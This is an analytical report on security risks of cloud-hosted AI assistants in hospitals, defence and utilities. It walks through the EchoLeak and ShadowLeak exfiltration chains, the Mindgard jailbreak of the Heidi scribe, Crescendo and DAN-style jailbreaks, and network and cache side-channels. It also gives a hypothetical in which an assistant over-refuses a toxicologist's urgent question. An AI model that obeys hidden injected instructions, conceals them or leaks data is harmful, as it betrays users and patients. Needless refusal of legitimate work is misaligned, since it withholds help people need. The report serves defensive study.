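# Cloud-hosted AI assistants in critical settings: attack surface, harms and residual risk

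## What a cloud-hosted assistant is and what makes a setting critical

A cloud-hosted AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out small tasks using a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Google, and the assistant reaches it over the internet. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Models to Services*, their survey of the security of such services, that few organisations have the processors, data and engineers needed to train and run a large model. Most, including hospitals and ministries, therefore have little choice but to rent access to one. They get a capable tool quickly, but they come to depend on a system that they did not build and can inspect only in part.

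### From question to answer

A hospital might use an assistant that reads patients' messages from its website and referral letters from other practices. The assistant drafts replies for staff and can queue repeat prescriptions, which go no further until a clinician approves them. This hospital is hypothetical, but its software is ordinary.

A patient writes that she is nearly out of blood-pressure tablets and has felt dizzy since Tuesday. A nurse opens the message and clicks a button to draft a reply. The application, meaning the software around the model, then assembles one long text. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to write plainly, never change a dose, and point out any symptom that needs a doctor that day. The nurse's request (the user input) and the patient's message come next. The application also searches the hospital's records and adds whatever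 looks relevant, perhaps the patient's medication list and last referral letter, a step developers call retrieval-augmented generation. The text also describes the available tools, such as one that looks up a blood test and one that queues a repeat prescription.

All of this goes to the provider's application programming interface (API). Software there checks who is calling, enforces usage limits and may run a separate filter, often a smaller model, that blocks prohibited requests. The text then reaches the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model produces its output one token at a time.

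That output can be a request to use a tool instead of prose, in which case the application looks up the blood test, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop may run several times before the model produces a draft. The model has no direct access to the prescription system, and the application's code determines whether a request is carried out. A developer can therefore rule out some actions whatever the model writes, for instance by letting the tool queue only drugs on the patient's repeat list. The finished draft may pass through one more filter before it appears on the nurse's screen, and the prescription waits for the clinician.

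The model receives the system prompt, the nurse's request and the referral letter as one sequence of tokens. Developers rank their own instructions first, then the user's, then anything the application has fetched. A security engineer would draw a trust boundary, a line between inputs that deserve different levels of trust, at each step of that ranking. But Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces the ranking. Training can make a model likely to follow the system prompt over a stray sentence in a referral letter, but it cannot provide the guarantee that ordinary software gets from keeping commands and data separate.

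### Who controls what

Five parties contribute to that reply. The provider runs the model and its interface. The developer writes the application and the system prompt. The operator, here the hospital, deploys the assistant and is responsible for the consequences. The user is the nurse. Outside sources supply text that the assistant reads. They include the practice that sent the referral and the patient, who wrote to her hospital and may not know that an assistant is involved.

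Real arrangements are often more complicated. New Zealand's emergency departments use an AI scribe, which RNZ says records consultations and drafts clinical notes, referral letters and follow-up summaries. The Australian company Heidi Health develops the scribe and names another firm, Hendrix Health, as its New Zealand partner. The public health service, Health New Zealand, is the operator. Patients supply much of the content when they speak during consultations.

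An operator can decide which records the assistant may reach, who may log in and which actions need a person's approval, but it cannot retrain the model. Its control lies mostly in access, contracts and procedure. Aster DM Healthcare, a hospital group in the United Arab Emirates, told The National that it assesses every AI system before giving it access to patient information, keeps that information in the country and forbids outside providers to train their models on it. The company also said it has turned down products that could not meet its rules on where data is stored. These are the company's own claims.

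How much more the operator can see and change depends on the form of deployment. Zhou and colleagues distinguish several forms, three of which matter most for hospitals, banks and government offices.

With a public interface, the provider controls the model, the servers and the gateway, and customers see only what the gateway returns. Dedicated deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, run the model in an environment that the customer controls or audits. A reseller is another company that passes traffic between the customer and the provider.

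| | Public interface | Dedicated deployment | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its training | Provider | Provider | Upstream provider, on the reseller's word |
| Servers and logs | Provider | Customer controls or audits them | Reseller and upstream provider |
| System prompt, retrieval, tools | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Access to records, approval steps | Operator | Operator | Operator |
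| What the customer can check | Outputs and the bill | Also the environment, as far as the contract allows | Outputs and the bill, but not which model answered |

The weakness in the reseller column has been seen in practice. Zhou and colleagues report a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial services that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the 31 access points, the distribution of outputs differed from that of Meta's published models. The hosts may not have acted in bad faith, since compressing a model to save money can also change its behaviour. The auditors could make this comparison only because Meta had released the models. With a closed model, a customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. The assistant a hospital uses may differ from the one it tested months earlier.

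Dedicated deployment helps with this and with confidentiality. The largest example is GenAI.mil, a platform run by the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The platform opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. According to the department, the military version of ChatGPT works inside its own secure environment and may handle sensitive but unclassified information. The department is a developer as well as an operator. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform has more than 100,000 custom agents, which are assistants set up for particular tasks.

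An assistant in a private environment can still take in outside text, including web pages that anyone could have written. Gemini on GenAI.mil can check its answers against stored Google search results. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worried about how those results might affect the integrity of the platform's data.

Providers can also try to control use by contract. Anthropic's Claude is absent from GenAI.mil because the company wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted access for all "lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). An operator planning to rely on one model for years should probably consider the risk of a similar dispute.

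### How widely organisations use them

New Zealand piloted its AI scribe with 10 clinicians at the Hawke's Bay emergency department over two months. In October 2025, the government announced that 1,000 doctors and front-line emergency staff would get it. By March 2026 the number was 1,250, according to eHealthNews.nz, and Health New Zealand was seeking approval for more than 1,000 further licences, mainly for mental health teams.

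Patients already ask chatbots about their health without going through a hospital. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim, from early 2026, that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask about health. The same article reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of chatbots as the year's biggest health technology hazard, partly because nobody has validated the general-purpose versions for care. When a patient asks ChatGPT directly, no hospital has chosen the tool, limited its access or had a clinician check the answer before the patient acts on it.

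Defence has the largest workplace user numbers. GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. At the end of August 2026, the department counted 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. About three weeks later, a senior official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. ChatGPT and Grok arrived between the two counts, which may explain the increase, but the first count is a running total and the second is weekly, so the growth is hard to judge.

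It is less clear how much utilities use hosted assistants. In February 2026, the chief executive of Dubai's electricity and water authority said that its assistant, Rammas, had handled over 12 million customer inquiries without human intervention (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*). Rammas dates from 2017, before companies sold today's kind of assistant, so the total is better evidence of automated customer service than of hosted language models. In the United States, even regulators lack basic figures on utilities' use of AI. Connecticut's attorney general has asked for a review because the extent of AI use in the state's utilities is not public (WSHU, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). New York's regulator voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year. *New York to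 begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the current uses.

The number of users doesn't show what they do with the tool, which in defence is mostly paperwork. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting. But the same department is also building AI into weapons and command systems, a very different use meant to make soldiers faster and, in the words of its technology chief, "as lethal as possible" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*).

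### What makes a setting critical

This report applies "critical" to individual uses because it is a poor label for a whole sector. A critical setting is a use in which a wrong output or action can cause serious harm before anyone corrects it.

Severity is the harm a plausible error could do, such as death or injury, the loss of a family's income, or a district left without water. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the damage and how hard that would be. A mistaken payment, which a bank can sometimes recall, is easier to reverse than a wrong tablet that a patient has already swallowed. Time is how long a person has to catch the error.

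A setting is critical if a wrong output could cause serious harm and the time someone needs to notice and correct the error (*c*) could plausibly exceed the time between the output and irreparable harm (*h*). Reversible harms have a long *h*. An operator can make a use less critical by lengthening *h*, for example by holding payments overnight, or by shortening *c* with better checks.

A hospital canteen's chatbot gives opening hours, the menu and prices. It would count as critical by sector, because it is in a hospital, but not by consequence, because a customer who is told the wrong price for soup finds out at the till. If a visitor with a severe nut allergy asks whether the soup is safe, however, a wrong answer could be fatal, *h* is a few minutes, and nobody is checking the answer. That question is a critical use of an otherwise trivial product. The hospital can remove this use by having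 the chatbot refer every allergy question to the kitchen staff, provided that it reliably does so.

An office assistant in a city administration can become critical when its use changes. It summarises e-mail, and on most days an omitted line leads to nothing worse than an awkward phone call. During a flood, the same staff use it to condense incoming reports. If it omits the line about a closed bridge, an evacuation bus could take that road twenty minutes later. The same error in the same software is now more severe, and staff have much less time to catch it. An operator that assessed the assistant only once, on the day of purchase, would have classed it as non-critical.

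A list of critical sectors may be adequate for deciding which organisations have to report, but it is too coarse for deciding which uses need protection. Its advantage is that an inspector can apply it without knowing anything about the tool, whereas a definition by consequence requires the operator to find out what its staff do with the tool, and that changes. Jim Nightingale of Mindgard, a security testing company that had jailbroken the New Zealand scribe in a test, warned in the Otago Daily Times of "scope creep", in which doctors might start asking such a tool for diagnoses because their institution had approved it for writing notes. This is a tester's conjecture rather than an observation of doctors at work, but it is plausible. Such a shift would not change how a sector list classifies the scribe, because it would still be in a hospital.

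The imaginary hospital assistant meets the definition for only some of its tasks. A draft reply about parking is harmless, but a queued prescription for the wrong patient could injure someone. The easiest time to stop that error is before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, so the main safeguard is the clinician's approval, which works only if the clinician actually checks the prescription. A clinician approving the sixtieth item of the afternoon nominally has time to catch an error but may be too rushed to check properly.

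The dizziness is the harder case. Suppose the assistant drafts a friendly note about the tablets but omits the symptom, and the nurse is busy and reads only the draft, not the patient's message beneath it. The draft contains no prohibited text, and no tool has malfunctioned. Because the draft looks fine, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to correct it, and *c* runs until the patient writes again or arrives at the emergency department.

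## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary mistakes

In the hypothetical hospital example, the assistant left a patient's dizziness out of its draft by mistake. An attacker could have caused the same omission by hiding an instruction in a letter, and the nurse would have seen no difference. The hospital still needs to know which happened, because the remedies differ. A clearer system prompt may prevent careless omissions, but an attacker will respond to it by trying something else.

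### Four kinds of failure

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user normally types it, and it mostly breaks the provider's rules, such as a ban on explaining how to make a nerve agent. The harm usually falls on other people, when the user acts on the model's output.

Prompt injection is input that overrides the developer's instructions. In direct injection, the user types that input. For example, a bank's customer might persuade the bank's assistant to quote a rate that the developer told it never to offer. In indirect injection, an outsider hides the overriding text in something the assistant reads, such as an email, a web page or a scanned letter. The user may have only asked for a summary.

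An unprovoked error is a wrong output that nobody tried to cause. For example, the model may misread a dose, invent a reference or leave out an important symptom.

| | Who supplies the input | Whose rules it breaks | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The provider's, sometimes also the developer's | Third parties, or the user |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer's | The operator and the people it serves |
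| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, through content the assistant reads | The developer's, against the user's wishes | The user, the operator and anyone whose data is within reach |
| Unprovoked error | Anyone, with no intent to mislead the model | Nobody's on purpose | Whoever relies on the output |

Writers disagree on what counts as jailbreaking and what counts as prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as one possible goal of prompt injection, alongside stealing data and misusing tools. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives "DAN" as an example of prompt injection. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a role-play prompt that got ChatGPT past its content filters, and Kumari's *Explained* uses it as a standard example of a jailbreak. The British government's guidance *AI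 Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to gain "access to the model's internal workings". That description is a poor fit, since most jailbreakers only type text and don't change the model's internals.

The table's columns are more useful than the names because they help show who can fix the fault. A provider can retrain a model that explains nerve agents, but it can do much less about a bank's assistant that quotes the wrong rate, because only the developer knows the correct rate and can make the application check it.

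### Why jailbreaks work

A model first learns from an enormous body of text, including chemistry textbooks, crime novels and reports on malware. In safety training, the provider then shows the model requests that it should decline and rewards it for declining them. The knowledge remains in the model, and the training changes only when the model will use it.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons why this training can fail in their 2023 paper *Jailbroken*, one of which they called competing objectives. A provider trains its model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them. These aims usually don't conflict, but a jailbreaker writes a request that makes them conflict, for example by setting up a story in which the model plays an expert who has no restrictions. The model's helpfulness training rewards continuing the story, while its safety training rewards stopping. Whether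 the model refuses depends on the exact text, because nothing in the model guarantees that refusal takes priority.

Their other reason was mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. A model learns rare languages, odd spellings and simple codes from its initial training data, but the provider's examples of requests to refuse include far fewer of these forms. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse. Conversations can evade safeguards in a similar way. In 2024, Microsoft described a technique called Crescendo, in which the user starts with harmless questions and moves by small steps towards restricted content. According to Kumari, Microsoft said that this could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

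Wei and colleagues studied the models of 2023, and providers have since added a great deal of training and filtering. But neither cause is easy to remove. A model that refused every unusual instruction would be of little use, and nobody can write a training example for every form a request might take. Outputs also vary from one attempt to the next, so an attacker whose prompt fails can change a few words and try again.

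A pharmacist and a poisoner can ask about the same lethal dose in the same words, and more training examples would not solve this problem. The model receives only the text and perhaps a note from the application about who has logged in, and it cannot check what users claim about themselves. The provider therefore has to choose an answer for everyone who might send that text.

### Why injection works

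Prompt injection can work even when a model's safety training has no gaps. An instruction to copy a project summary into a web address is harmless in most contexts, so a provider would have no reason to train its model to refuse it. The instruction is dangerous only when an attacker wrote it, and the model has trouble identifying the author.

When an ordinary program looks up a customer in a database, the programmer can send the command and the customer's name separately. The database then treats anything typed into the name field as a name, even if it is a command. A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens, and any part can affect what the model writes next. Reddy and Gujral point out that developers cannot clean natural language as strictly as structured inputs, because it has no fixed form to check it against.

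A developer can label a letter as outside content and tell the model not to obey it. This helps, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the letter, and the model has to interpret them too. The model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. If a nurse asks what the referring doctor wants, the assistant has to recognise "please repeat the blood test in two weeks" as an instruction and report it without acting on it. People do this easily by keeping track of who is talking to whom, but models have learned to do it only most of the time.

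### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. It can read an employee's email and the files the employee has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built EchoLeak, an attack that stole data through Copilot, and reported it privately to Microsoft. In their scenario, the attacker has no account at the target company and cannot query its Copilot, but can email the company.

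Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's disclosure:

1. The attacker sends an employee a message that looks like routine business. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, but the message read like a request to its human recipient and got past.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and fetches the attacker's email along with internal documents. The employee need not have opened the email.
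3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive details from the material it has retrieved and writes them into a web address in its answer. A filter should have removed outside links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The address belongs to an image. The chat window loads images automatically, so displaying the answer is enough to send the request, and the stolen details travel inside the address.
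5. The window would normally refuse to load an image from an unknown site. The attacker gets around this by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the list of approved addresses, which then contacts the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. The employee might notice only a broken image. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click", though the employee still has to use Copilot in a way that brings up the email.

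Microsoft's safeguards could handle simpler versions of the attack. The classifier would have flagged a blunt command to Copilot, the filter removed ordinary links, and the list of approved sites blocked unknown ones. The researchers found an exception to each safeguard and combined them. In Aim's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that other assistants that retrieve documents may have the same weakness.

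Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had to do nothing. That is an advantage of hosting, but customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both described an attack over the network that needed no privileges and no action by the user, so they presumably disagreed about the consequences.

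Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page goes further, stating that it is confirmed no customers were affected, but adds that Copilot's default settings had very likely left its readers' organisations at risk. Customers have to take much of this on trust, because the theft would have looked like a broken image to the employee and the request carrying the stolen data would have gone through Microsoft's own service.

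Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that came to light in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed in July. A malicious email led Copilot to collect sensitive information from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link before anything left the company, whereas Aim's researchers made EchoLeak work without a click.

### What an attacker needs to steal data

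The programmer Simon Willison saw EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three is open to this kind of theft. He had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products.

The theft would have failed if any one of these had been missing. If the assistant had been unable to read private data, it would have had nothing worth stealing. If it had been unable to read outside email, it would never have received the attacker's instructions. If Copilot's window had not loaded images or shown links, the stolen details would have stayed on the screen of an employee who was entitled to see them.

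Each removal makes the assistant less useful. Aim Security notes that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email, which closes the attacker's way in but also stops the assistant from summarising a supplier's message. Blocking the way out is often less disruptive, since few people need their assistant to load pictures from unknown websites. But a way out is easy to overlook, as happened with the Teams service in EchoLeak.

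ShadowLeak, another flaw from 2025, let attackers steal data through a feature that users wanted, the ability of ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search a user's Gmail account and browse the web. An email with visually hidden instructions led the tool to find sensitive messages and then visit an attacker's web address that included their contents. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and had fixed it by early August. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

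HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes an attack chain against a medical assistant, but the evidence is much weaker than for the older EchoLeak, which Microsoft acknowledged. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, says it examined a popular AI scribe after one of its researchers noticed a physician using it during an appointment in autumn 2025. The company claims to have found within two hours an attack chain that combined hidden indirect prompt injection with a vulnerable service for producing PDF files. It does not name the product, and it is the only source for the account.

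The imaginary hospital assistant has two of Willison's ingredients by design, since it searches patient records and reads messages that anyone can send through the website. Its replies provide the third, a way to send data out. If an attacker poses as a patient and hides instructions in a message, the assistant might put another patient's details into its draft, which the hospital would send to the attacker. The nurse who reads the draft can stop this if she notices that a detail belongs to someone else. If the hospital later sends routine replies automatically to save her time, it removes this check.

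Willison's three conditions describe what an attacker needs to steal data. An attacker who wants a wrong entry in a record or a better place in a queue only needs to get malicious content into an assistant whose output somebody acts on.

### The Heidi jailbreak

In EchoLeak, an outsider attacked a user who had done nothing wrong. The jailbreak of Heidi, the scribe in New Zealand's emergency departments, is harder to judge because the attacker acted as the user.

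Mindgard, the security testing company, began its audit on 3 February 2026 and found the problem the same day. Its testers used only typed prompts, and Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* claims that a technically minded clinician could do the same. The prompts got the scribe to disclose its system prompt, against its instructions, and then follow permissive rules instead of the developer's. In that state it gave instructions for making methamphetamine and bombs, suggested eight ways to kill someone with poison, and explained in detail how a doctor might steal a patient's identity.

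Heidi's answer to a more ordinary request matters more to a hospital. Its system prompt forbade it to suggest diagnoses, investigations or treatment. Mindgard invented a patient, a 58-year-old woman with fatigue, nausea, breathlessness on the stairs and what she took for indigestion. She had diabetes and high blood pressure, and her father had died of a heart attack at 62. She asked whether she had a stomach bug. Heidi declined to diagnose her before the jailbreak but gave a diagnosis afterwards. The test shows that the prohibition failed, but Mindgard does not assess the quality of the diagnosis.

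Mindgard had in effect carried out two attacks. Getting the bomb recipe was an ordinary jailbreak, because it broke a rule that providers commonly impose. Getting the diagnosis was direct prompt injection, because Heidi's developer had prohibited it, whereas a general-purpose chatbot may discuss a patient's symptoms.

According to Mindgard's timeline, Heidi Health first replied on 19 February that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports. Its security team asked for the details later that day. After receiving them on 23 February, the team called the finding relevant and said that new guardrails already blocked the attack. Mindgard retested, agreed on 1 March that the company had fixed the issues, and published its findings on 18 March.

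According to Green's RNZ article *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, said the company had identified the problem and its fixes before Mindgard got in touch. This is compatible with the timeline, since Mindgard first contacted Heidi more than two weeks after the test. Welsh also called the post "an overclaim, with no patient data exposure, no system impact, and no user harm". Sonny Taite, Health New Zealand's director of digital innovation and AI, called the problem a "minor issue" confined to an isolated test session. In his view, the episode showed that the safeguards around the software worked as intended.

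Nobody disputes that the test exposed no patient data, but this is largely because Mindgard used accounts it had created for research and did not try to reach real records. Taite's claim about safeguards is stronger than the evidence allows. The rules in the system prompt failed, and although the separation from hospital systems held, Mindgard never tried to cross it.

Mindgard's evidence has a gap too, because the company does not specify which version of Heidi it tested. Health NZ endorsed only the Enterprise version, after privacy and security reviews and a review by its expert group on AI. The Enterprise version may well have behaved the same way, but Mindgard's post does not establish that.

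### Is it a flaw in the product?

Welsh says no, because a user has to run a deliberate sequence of manipulations in his own session and then choose to act on the output. Anyone could do the same with a general-purpose chatbot, and Welsh calls this "a known property of large language models, not a vulnerability in Heidi's product".

This position is reasonable if a flaw is defined as something that lets a person cross a boundary. The clinician in this scenario gains no access to anyone's records and no powers she lacked before, since she could already ask ChatGPT for an opinion on a patient. The disclosure policy that Heidi Health (2026) issued in March has a similar emphasis, with login and authorisation faults and exposure of patient records listed first in its scope.

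Mindgard argues that Heidi counted as an administrative tool only as long as it did not diagnose anyone. It says a model that can diagnose after a few prompts had that ability all along, and it calls such abilities "undisclosed features". Mindgard also disputes the comparison with ChatGPT. A doctor who turns to ChatGPT must leave the approved software and re-enter the patient's details, so she is likely to notice what she is doing. With the scribe, she is already in the approved software, the patient's details are there, and her employer has vouched for the tool. Any harm from the diagnosis also falls on the patient rather than on the doctor who chose to break the rule.

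Australia's regulator has not settled the question. In reporting the jailbreak, Green mentioned that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) was reviewing Heidi, but the jailbreak did not prompt that review. The TGA had been reviewing scribes for 12 months by early August 2026, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), so the review must have started about half a year before Mindgard's test. The agency looked closely at the 12 most widely used scribes, including Heidi. It concluded that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices and that two probably did not, and it needed more information on the other two. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* gives these totals but not the finding for each product.

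Even a verdict on Heidi might not have covered the jailbreak. Under the TGA guidance, a scribe is likely to be a medical device if, for example, it suggests diagnoses or treatments, and is exempt from regulation only if it is intended solely for other work. A scribe that gives a diagnosis only after a user has bypassed its instructions fits neither description well. However, Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, complained that suppliers lacked controls for foreseeable risks. After Mindgard's post, a jailbreak by a hurried doctor would probably count as foreseeable.

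Whether the jailbreak revealed a flaw depends on what the operator relied on. If Health New Zealand approved the scribe believing that it could not diagnose, Mindgard proved that belief wrong, even though the test harmed no one. If the approval instead relied on clinicians reading every note and answering for their own decisions, the jailbreak changed little. Welsh is right that language models are known to have this weakness, but that is also a reason not to let a safety argument depend on a system prompt.

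The answer may soon matter more, because Heidi plans to turn its scribe into a "care partner" that suggests clinical decisions and takes "supervised action", according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status*. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that yields only bad text in a plain chatbot can become a command to read, write or send in an assistant with tools. Information Age also reports that Heidi runs mostly on its own clinical AI technology. To the extent that this includes the model, Heidi is the provider as well as the developer and cannot refer the problem to a supplier.

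### Three borderline cases

A patient could add white text on a white background to his referral letter, telling the assistant to mark the case as urgent. This would be indirect prompt injection, because the text comes from an outside source, the patient, and overrides the developer's instructions on urgency. It would harm the people behind him in the queue even though no private data would leave the hospital. In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025), a GP, calls such attacks an inherent vulnerability of healthcare agents.

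Suppose instead that the letter contains nothing hidden. The referring doctor writes "please double her blood-pressure tablets", meaning that the hospital's doctor should consider it, and the assistant queues the higher dose although its system prompt forbids it to change doses. The cause is the same, since the model has treated a sentence in a document as a command. But Natanzi and Tang reserve "prompt injection" for content that an attacker controls, so without an attacker this is an unprovoked error. A hospital that tested its assistant only with hostile letters could easily miss it.

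Cases in which a user insists on a falsehood are harder to classify. For example, a user might tell the assistant repeatedly that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a blood thinner, until it agrees. The combination can cause serious bleeding. If the user believes the claim, the assistant has made an ordinary mistake, although his pressure helped cause it. If he knows the claim is false and is trying to get past a safeguard, he is attempting a jailbreak. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes a deliberate attempt of this kind, in which testers gave a medical chatbot a forged official notice retracting a Covid vaccine. An honest user's conversation and a dishonest user's could be identical word for word, so the operator could not tell from its logs which user was lying. Checking drug interactions against a trusted database would protect the patient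 in either case.

A child has swallowed a pesticide, and a toxicologist asks the assistant what dose is lethal and how the poison acts. The assistant refuses because the question resembles one a poisoner might ask. Nobody has attacked the assistant and no prohibited text has appeared, but the safeguard itself has caused an unprovoked error, and the child may have very little time. If the toxicologist then gets her answer by rewording the question as a scene from a novel, she has jailbroken the assistant, and the log will look much like that of someone planning a murder.

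## Where a hosted assistant can be attacked

An assistant's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can influence it or get information from it. EchoLeak used two of them, an incoming email and an image address. The hospital assistant has others on the network and on the provider's servers, which no email filter would cover.

Zhou and colleagues used 120 studies to map where hosted models in general can be attacked. They identify five trust boundaries and six classes of adversary. One adversary is a user who only sends queries, and another is a customer who uploads examples to train the model further (fine-tuning). A content injector plants text in something the assistant reads. A side-channel observer never sees the text but learns from traces such as response times or packet sizes. The provider and any intermediary form another class because they handle everything the customer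 sends. A supply-chain attacker tampers with the data, model files or software that the provider builds on.

| Boundary | Who can cross it | What could go wrong at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Client and interface | Users, customers who fine-tune, observers on the network | An eavesdropper works out that a clinic's requests concern abortion |
| One customer and another | Customers who share the provider's servers | A stranger confirms that someone is using the hospital's system prompt |
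| Instructions and content | Users and content injectors | A planted guideline changes the advice in a draft |
| Customer and provider | The provider or an intermediary | A cheaper model takes over and omits symptoms |
| Provider and suppliers | Supply-chain attackers | The model has a hidden behaviour that the hospital's tests never trigger |

Researchers have studied some parts of the attack surface more than others. Of the 120 studies, 53 deal with a model's behaviour, mostly jailbreaks and prompt injection, while only four of the 70 attack and measurement studies involve a side-channel observer. Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies of behaviour, so the real imbalance is probably larger. A boundary may have few known attacks because few people have looked for them.

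### What the network gives away

The nurse's request and the assistant's draft are encrypted as they travel between the hospital and the provider. Encryption hides the words, but an observer can still see how large each packet is and when it arrives. Many assistants stream their output, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the sizes and timing of the packets depend on the text.

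In 2024, Weiss and others trained a model to turn packet lengths back into words. It reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and inferred the topic of 55%, according to Zhou and colleagues. Some companies responded by adding random padding, so that packet size no longer matched token length.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to recognise one topic from encrypted traffic, which is easier than recovering the text. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings, holding back 20 of the versions for testing. Guessing would have scored about 50%, but the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28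 models according to the results table, or 17 according to the paper's text.

An eavesdropper would rarely find half the traffic on one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the classifier would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, it could catch a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. But the projection rests on a small sample. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to catch half of the conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated questions could cause that drop. The perfect scores therefore probably mean that no false alarm occurred in a sample of about that size, which is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

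McDonald and Bar Or collected these results before providers deployed fixes. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft's fix adds text of random length to each piece of the response. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, it reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

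Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, nevertheless describes the remaining risk as no longer practical. That may be right, because a classifier that scores in the low nineties can still raise many false alarms. In the main experiment, the same model scored 93.4% without padding, but an eavesdropper using it to catch one target conversation in ten would have had to accept more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and the projection still showed no false alarms when the classifier had to catch only one conversation in twenty.

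Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* that streamed traffic still carries this kind of information. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of request, such as coding or summarising, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six types. But they ran small open models on their own server, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list of possible answers, so the results don't show whether the padding at OpenAI or Microsoft still works.

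An observer outside the hospital would see all its nurses' traffic mixed together and have trouble connecting a topic with a patient. A clinic with one doctor and a narrow specialty has less protection, because anyone who sees a patient walk in can guess whom the next request concerns. Microsoft suggests turning streaming off for sensitive use, so the nurse would wait a few seconds and then receive the whole draft at once.

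### Caches that customers share

Many prompts start with the same long text, usually a system prompt. With prompt caching, a provider can keep the results of processing that text and reuse them for the next prompt that starts the same way. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that prompt caching cut costs by 41% to 79% in tests of three commercial models on long tasks.

A response also starts sooner when the provider has already processed and cached the beginning of the prompt. If customers share a cache, a customer can send a guess and learn from how soon the response starts whether someone else recently sent text with the same beginning.

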